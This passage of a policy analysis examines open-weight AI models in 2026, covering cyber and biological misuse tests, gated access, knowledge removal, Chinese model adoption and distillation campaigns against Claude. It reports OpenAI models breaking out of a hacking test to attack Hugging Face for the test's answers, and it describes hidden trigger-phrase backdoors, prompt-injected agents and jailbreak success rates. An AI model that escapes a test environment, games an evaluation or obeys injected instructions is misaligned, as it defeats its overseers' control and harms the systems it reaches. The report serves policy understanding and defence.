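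It is less clear that this attack depended on open weights. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models. Tenable describes the open-source parts as Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, programs that direct a model's actions. Either can work with a closed model.

Laboratory tests give a better idea of how quickly open models are improving. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, and a month later Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. The simulation has no defenders or alarms, so finishing it shows that a model can break into a small, badly protected network but is much weaker evidence that it could break into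 a bank's.

By October the security firm Irregular had tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in December. Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks, even though the testers had not modified it.

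CAISI found that GLM-5.2 rejected most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused to develop attacks step by step when CAISI gave no reason. An attacker who leaves out his motive would therefore not need to remove the safeguards. The safety non-profit SaferAI also found that the model refused none of the hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

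*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Open weights probably make this worse, because attackers who run a model themselves leave no records with an AI company.

### Biological misuse

Evidence about biological misuse comes from tests of models rather than known attacks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed.

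OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. If open models lagged by the usual six months or so, they would have reached a similar level in early 2026. Public tests neither confirm nor rule this out. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were right, and wrong answers could mislead an attacker.

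Even with correct answers from a model, someone building a biological weapon still has to get materials and do difficult laboratory work. Models therefore give the most help to small groups that have some skill but no expert to ask. China's government already employs expert biologists, so a published model adds little to what it could do. The government also has reason to fear such groups, and Amodei thinks this may make limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons possible.

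### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The case for openness is strongest in software, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it and protect everyone who installs the fix. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. These are the company's own figures, but finding even a fraction of that many flaws would be a real benefit. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs.

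Attackers have the easier task, however, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to protect everything, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out. Many organisations take months to install fixes, and some old equipment never receives them. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reports that security experts expect low-level criminals to be among those who gain most, because AI supplies the expertise they lacked. Skilled state hackers gain less from any one release. Mishcon de Reya argues that restricting weights does little against attackers who can train their own model or steal someone else's.

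A July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers publish open models, became the standard example in this argument. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

After the attack on Hugging Face, its security team had over 17,000 recorded events to examine. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished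 in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the attack. They had broken out of a hacking test, for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals, and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact, but did not name GLM-5.2.

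A Chinese open-weight model helped an American company defend itself, and closed weights did not prevent the attack. But Hugging Face needed a capable model without the usual restrictions, and publishing weights is only one way to provide that. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. Having such access before the attack might have solved the problem, although the logs would still have gone to an outside company. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models and signed the July letter defending them, wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

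Pathogens are much harder to defend against than software flaws because a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software fix takes to reach computers. Researchers have to develop and test the vaccine, factories have to make it, and health services have to deliver it. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei argues that this delay gives attackers an advantage. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even when it goes well.

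The letter's signatories do not answer his point about biology, and their example of defenders who need comparable models comes from cybersecurity. Open models could still help vaccine researchers, especially in countries or laboratories that cannot afford closed ones. But there are far fewer such laboratories than organisations with software to protect, so it would be easier to vet them and give them access without publishing the weights. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger for a model with dangerous biological skills than for one that is good at finding software bugs.

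### Gated access and models without dangerous skills

Gated access means letting only vetted users use a model while the developer keeps the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to large technology and security companies, including Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, and to dozens of other organisations that maintain important software. This let them look for flaws in their own systems before similar models became widely available. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a comparable programme with two levels of access for approved defenders.

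Such programmes can miss people who need them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a popular program may never apply. The programmes can also worry foreign governments. Chinese officials fear that the United States could turn Mythos into a cyber weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). The head start from these programmes also ends when someone publishes an equally good model.

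In August, Z.ai tried a shorter form of gating with GLM-5.3. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, while selected security partners could use the model. It then published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest hacking models restricted. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but too short for most organisations to install the fixes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned beforehand that releasing the weights would probably speed up cyber threats significantly, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

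Another approach is to release the weights of models that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the subject. The models resisted this training over ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and removing the text did not harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

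Removing only part of a model's biology training data seems to do little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological skills when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full amount.

Filtering also forces a developer to train a second model if it wants trusted users to have the missing knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method AE Studio and Anthropic have tested that avoids the need for a second model. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, most of the learning goes into the virology module. The developer can later delete that module to remove much of the knowledge, so it could publish the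 reduced model and keep the full one for vetted laboratories.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and general performance stayed about the same. Restoring the deleted knowledge with further training was about as hard as adding it to a model trained on filtered data. But further training restored almost all of the knowledge in a model that had supposedly "unlearned" the subjects after ordinary training.

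The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text on a subject, which is not the same as how much they could help an attacker. Larger models remained better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they lost more relative to a same-sized model with nothing removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company does not use the method in Claude and is not sure it ever will.

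The method looks more promising for virology than for hacking. Most people who use a model for office work or programming don't need it to know advanced virology. But finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing code, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Even a clean separation would protect the public only if other developers used the method too, because an attacker could otherwise download a model that still has the dangerous knowledge.

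## If American companies hold back their weights, do Chinese models take their place?

Supporters of open weights base their best security argument on the spread of Chinese models among American companies. They argue that if American companies keep their strongest models closed, developers will build on whatever good model is free, and China will set the technical standard.

The argument is that companies that adopt Chinese models come to depend on them, which gives China leverage. A company picks a Chinese model because it is good and costs little. Its engineers get used to the model, write their software around it and train it further on the company's own data, until it is hard to replace. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that wide adoption would create such leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". There is good evidence that companies choose Chinese models for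 their cost and adapt them, but much less that engineers get used to them or that companies become dependent on them.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, under a licence that allows any use, including commercial use. The model has about 750 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token, which keeps running costs down. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for its Opus models, according to 龙's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

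GLM-5.2 ranked first among open models in Artificial Analysis's index and third among all models then available. The government had taken two of Anthropic's strongest models off the market four days before GLM-5.2's release. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. On a public test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 per cent.

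Axios reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley praised the model. Others doubted that it meant much for the AI race. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued that China still lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier.

Moonshot announced the much larger Kimi K3 a month later and published its weights in late July. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot conceded in its announcement, also titled *Kimi K3*, that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But it came second only to Fable 5 on one outside test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

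Kimi K3's advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was its open weights, not its price. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An average task cost about $0.94, roughly the same as with GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The release still rattled investors, and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, Fortune reported.

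### American companies that use Chinese models

In April 2026 two House committees began investigating which American companies used Chinese models, and three companies gave the committees details. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb said its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

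DoorDash, the food delivery company, has used 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Its managers plan to keep the most sensitive tasks with an American provider and use Chinese models, which are far cheaper, for routine analysis, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

Anysphere, which sells the popular programming tool Cursor, went further and trained Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on top of a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. SpaceX, which signed the July letter in defence of open weights, has since bought Anysphere.

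Sam Bresnick, who studies Chinese AI at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose these models because of their price and because engineers can adapt them to a particular job. The three companies fit that description. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, also uses a version of Qwen that it has substantially retrained. These cases are good evidence for the cost and adaptation steps.

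Figures for the whole market are more dramatic but harder to interpret. The House investigation found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 34 trillion tokens in the week to 9 August, compared with 9 trillion for American models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported these numbers in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), but they come from OpenRouter's public rankings. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter were still Chinese, according to Reuters.

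Both figures count users all over the world, so neither measures China's share of the American market. The 41 per cent is also a share of open models only. OpenRouter makes prices easy to compare, so it probably attracts customers who care about them, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, provides a better indication. In June 2026 open models from all countries handled nearly a third of the AI requests on its platform, as 龙 reported. Chinese models lead among open models, but American companies probably still use closed American models for most of their AI work.

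### How hard it is to switch away

OpenRouter is the easiest place to check whether developers stay with a model out of habit, because they can switch there with little effort. In the same August week, use of a new DeepSeek model on OpenRouter quadrupled and use of American models doubled, so customers who switched that quickly are not very attached to any one model.

Replacing a Chinese model is harder for a company that has adapted it. DoorDash told the House investigators that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses elsewhere almost immediately. This is one company's estimate, and Anysphere, which built its main product on a Chinese model, might give a longer one.

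Luong describes a loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. She finds that some design and training methods from Chinese laboratories have already become industry standards, which is the closest China comes to setting the technical standard. But anyone, including OpenAI and Google, can use a published method, so these methods give China influence and experience without the control that a supplier of essential equipment has. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese chipmakers may benefit more directly, because a popular open model gives them something to optimise their chips for.

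China cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, but it could withhold the next one. A company that depends on Chinese models would more likely face an ageing model or new charges than a sudden loss of service. Bresnick warned that a company could "wake up one day" and find that it no longer gets updates, after building its software on the assumption that the models would keep improving. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

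Customers of closed American models face a more sudden risk, as the government's June order against Anthropic showed. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote in August that such unpredictable orders would encourage customers to switch to Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that unpredictability made things worse but thought price mattered more.

The two House chairmen argue that Chinese models would be harder to remove than Huawei's network equipment was, because a developer can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Composer 2 is evidence that developers can do this. But DoorDash's estimate suggests that replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a radio on a tower, provided the company knows it is using the model.

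### What using a Chinese model reveals to China

The answer depends first on whose computers run the model. Anyone using DeepSeek's app or website sends everything to the company's service. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called that service "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported.

A company that downloads the weights and runs them on an American server sends DeepSeek nothing, because weights cannot transmit data by themselves. The House chairmen accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Data can still leak in other ways. Models often come with other files, and a flaw in widely used loading software let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs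 New Controls* (2026). A company can guard against this by inspecting the files and limiting the server's internet access.

Hidden behaviour is harder to guard against because it lies in the weights. A developer could train a model to work normally except when it meets a rare phrase, and a tester who never tried the phrase would notice nothing. The House investigation cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A bank that used such a model for programming could end up with weaknesses in its software that anyone might exploit. The fault may be a side effect of training the models to avoid certain subjects, and the finding doesn't show that someone planted it.

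Outsiders have also tested how easily attackers can take over an AI agent that uses a Chinese model. In a typical attack, someone hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them when it reads the message. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions. When testers used tricks to get round the models' safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

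GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it worked. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness in 2025 was therefore a fault of particular DeepSeek models, and a company can't judge this risk by where a model was made. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the version Z.ai hosts could behave differently.

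Censorship is a separate problem that also remains when the model runs in the United States. CAISI listed it among the risks of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Slanted answers about Taiwan matter a great deal in a news service or a school, but hardly at all in a program that summarises complaints about holiday flats. Thomson Reuters says it retrained Qwen to meet its standards for "safety, accuracy and neutrality". A company can test whether such retraining has changed the model's answers to known sensitive questions, but those tests can't rule out a hidden fault it doesn't know to look for.

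| Risk | Service hosted in China | Weights on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | High | Low if the company checks the files and secures the server |
| Hidden faults in the model | Present | Present, though the company can test a fixed version |
| Censored or slanted answers | Present | Present, but retraining can reduce them |
| Loss of supply | The provider can end access at once | The current version keeps working, but updates may stop |

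### What Washington has done

The US government has imposed few of the restrictions it has discussed. According to TechRepublic, nearly 200 American start-ups opposed broad limits on Chinese models in July, arguing that these would raise their costs and strengthen the big closed providers. No general ban was in force on 28 July, TechRepublic reported. Officials also considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of copying American models, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. By 20 November, the administration had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters.

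That day, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder idea, which was to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

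Disclosure would help customers in cases like Cursor's, where the seller knew about the Chinese model and the buyers did not. But the plan as reported would treat a Qwen model on an American server much like a service hosted in China, even though the risk to customers' data is very different. The notice would be more useful if it also included where the model runs.

The House chairmen, both Republicans, published their report on the same day. Their 12 recommendations are not law. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The federal government would have to change some of its own systems. Reuters found in September that an official website was using an Alibaba model to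 help people search proposed regulations.

Keeping Chinese models out of American offices would not prevent some of the dangers in the House report. The chairmen describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also cite an estimate that someone could remove most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for $4,400.

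The Commerce Department added Z.ai, an important Chinese developer, to its Entity List in January 2025, well before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Foreign organisations on the list cannot receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence, but Americans may still download what Z.ai publishes. Nvidia offers GLM-5.2 to developers through its own trial service, according to its page *GLM-5.2*.

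### Would more American releases change this?

If an American company publishes a model's weights, Alibaba can use them as freely as Airbnb can. But to win customers from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, the model would only need to be about as good and as cheap to run, and Chinese developers would learn little from it about reaching the frontier. Publishing the best American model would win more customers but also give Chinese developers several months of progress. The market-share argument therefore supports releasing American models that match the best open Chinese ones, but does not require releasing frontier models.

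The highest-ranked American open model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, is the most serious attempt so far to close this gap, though its licence is stricter than GLM-5.2's. It is too early to know whether Meta's model will draw many users away from Chinese ones. Other American options include Nvidia's Nemotron and Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection AI.

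The companies with the best models have the least reason to publish them, since a free older model could take customers from a newer one. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that these companies keep even their older models closed, while Chinese start-ups gain attention, investors and recruits from open releases. The start-ups also lack the chips to serve large numbers of users themselves, so they lose less by letting others run their models.

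Chinese developers have other reasons to give away their models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites low training costs, national prestige and the chance to undermine American laboratories' revenue. The House chairmen add that state investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. An American company that tried to match their prices without such help would need another source of income.

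The chairmen propose a national effort to build American open-weight models. That addresses the shortage more directly than a ban, which would take away the Chinese models before there was a good replacement. The Chinese advantage might also shrink without any American action. Kimi K3 cost its users much more than Moonshot's earlier models did, and if Beijing keeps the most capable future Chinese models at home, American companies will have to look elsewhere for models that capable.

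## Can a closed model be copied by people who only use it?

Keeping a model's weights private prevents rivals from running it themselves, but not from training their own models on its answers. A copy made this way is never complete, but it can be good enough to win customers. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying models this way on a very large scale.

### How distillation works

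Suppose a developer wants its own model, the "student", to get better at repairing software. It writes thousands of tasks in which a program contains a bug, sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the replies. It then runs each repaired program, throws away the repairs that fail and removes near-duplicates. The developer trains the student on the remaining tasks and repairs. Finally, it tests the student on bugs it was not trained on to see whether its score has improved.

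Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The project appears in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

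The training method depends on how much of the teacher's working the developer can see. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the developer can see these probabilities, it usually adjusts the student until the student's probabilities match them. Let pₜ(v) be the teacher's probability for token v at position t in the text, and qₜ(v) the student's. Training then tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

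loss = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

The loss is zero only when the two models agree on the probability of every token at every position.

Providers of closed models usually return only text. The developer then trains the student to give a high probability to each token yₜ that the teacher wrote:

loss = − Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

For example, the teacher might give "but" a probability of 0.7, "however" 0.2 and "yet" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the loss at that position is about 0.09, and the student learns how suitable each of the three words is. If the developer has only the text, the student gets one word, probably "but", and learns to favour it.

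But over many answers, the teacher would write "however" about a fifth of the time, and the student would gradually learn the same proportions. On average, the loss calculated from text alone exceeds the loss calculated from the probabilities by an amount that training the student cannot change. Hiding the probabilities therefore forces a copier to collect more answers, but it does not prevent copying.

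A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's repeated attempts at a task, then train the student to produce more answers like those that scored well. Or the teacher can write new tasks for the student to practise on. In both cases the student learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the teacher's text.

### What a copy gains and what it misses

Distillation costs less than discovering the same skill because the teacher's developer has already paid for the many failed attempts a model makes when it learns to solve hard problems by trial and error. The student trains on filtered answers, so it sees mostly successful attempts.

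In January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics contest after training by trial and error, and 73 per cent after training on examples produced with DeepSeek's own R1 model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. But it had full access to R1's reasoning, which outsiders collecting answers from a closed model usually lack.

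The gains vary greatly from skill to skill. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls them "very jagged". A developer without a good training process for a skill can improve very quickly by collecting data from the model that is best at it, but may gain little in areas where its own training already works well.

Distillation is much worse at transferring broad knowledge. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style, and human judges rated them highly. But the models improved little on tasks that those answers did not cover. A copying model still has to learn most of what it knows from its own initial training, which needs a great deal of data and compute.

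A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to make the next advance. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work. Even Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation could not let China catch up with the United States. A student model can surpass its teacher only if its developer adds other training that works better than the teacher's.

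### What American companies allege

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo sent to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences. According to The News, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and that accounts linked to them had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from.

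Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the exchanges concentrated on programming, reasoning and using software tools, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths.

DeepSeek's share was the smallest. In some requests it asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and in others to grade answers against a marking scheme. It also asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

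Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Few customers who switch to a new model would move so many coordinated accounts at once.

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of running a larger campaign. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

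In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published new figures and attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts for five of them.

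| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Period | When Anthropic made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
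| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

Alibaba's two totals overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Better detection may explain part of the increase since February. Even so, DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its entire February figure.

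Outsiders cannot check these counts, but Anthropic has explained how it identified the companies. It matched internet addresses and the technical details of requests, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and found that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies saw some of the same activity on their own services. The joint advisory also supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies probably relied partly on information from the companies. Chinese laboratories very likely collected Claude's outputs in bulk, but the exact numbers are less certain.

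### How the accused replied

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported on them. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Their denial does not cover anything DeepSeek did with Claude in 2026.

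The Chinese government has been more forceful. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, dismissed the September advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

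### How much text the Alibaba campaign could have produced

Claude's reply in an exchange can be a one-word grade or a long piece of code, so any estimate of its total output depends on the assumed length. If Claude wrote 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) per exchange, 28.8 million exchanges would yield 57.6 billion tokens.

That is very little compared with the text used for a model's basic training. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as many. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, the campaign would have produced less than 1 per cent of the Qwen3 total.

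But it is a huge amount for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. There were 36 times as many exchanges as examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so Alibaba could have thrown most of the answers away and still had plenty. The campaign could have greatly improved particular skills in Qwen, though it could not have replaced the model's basic training.

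The text would also have been cheap. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for its Opus models, 57.6 billion tokens would cost $1.44 million. The real bill would be higher because customers also pay for the text they send, which can be very long in programming work. Assuming the same 2,000 tokens per exchange, the text from DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from February would have cost $7,500.

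The Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so Anthropic can't rely on one account's volume to find such a campaign. It has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a figure for its effect, and EconoTimes points out that there is none in the advisory or Anthropic's reports.

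The American government's case is not entirely consistent. In the April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also suggested that these abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the copies do well only on selected tests, the scores overstate how much distillation has narrowed the gap with American models.

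DeepSeek's own researchers gave the most useful estimate. They thought their lag of three to six months could grow to nine months without American models to distil, which would mean distillation saves them roughly three to six months. This is only a forecast, but a Chinese laboratory has little reason to exaggerate how much it depends on American models.

Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The company still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year until the new limits on overseas computing threatened a longer delay. The safeguards alone therefore seem to have delayed the model by weeks or perhaps a couple of months.

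Z.ai also made progress in other ways. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Distillation probably saves the leading Chinese laboratories several months, which is a lot compared with their lag of about half a year. But it cannot explain most of what their models can do. Without it, their models would still be capable, but they would arrive later and be weaker at the skills their developers found hardest to train.

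### Making a model harder to copy

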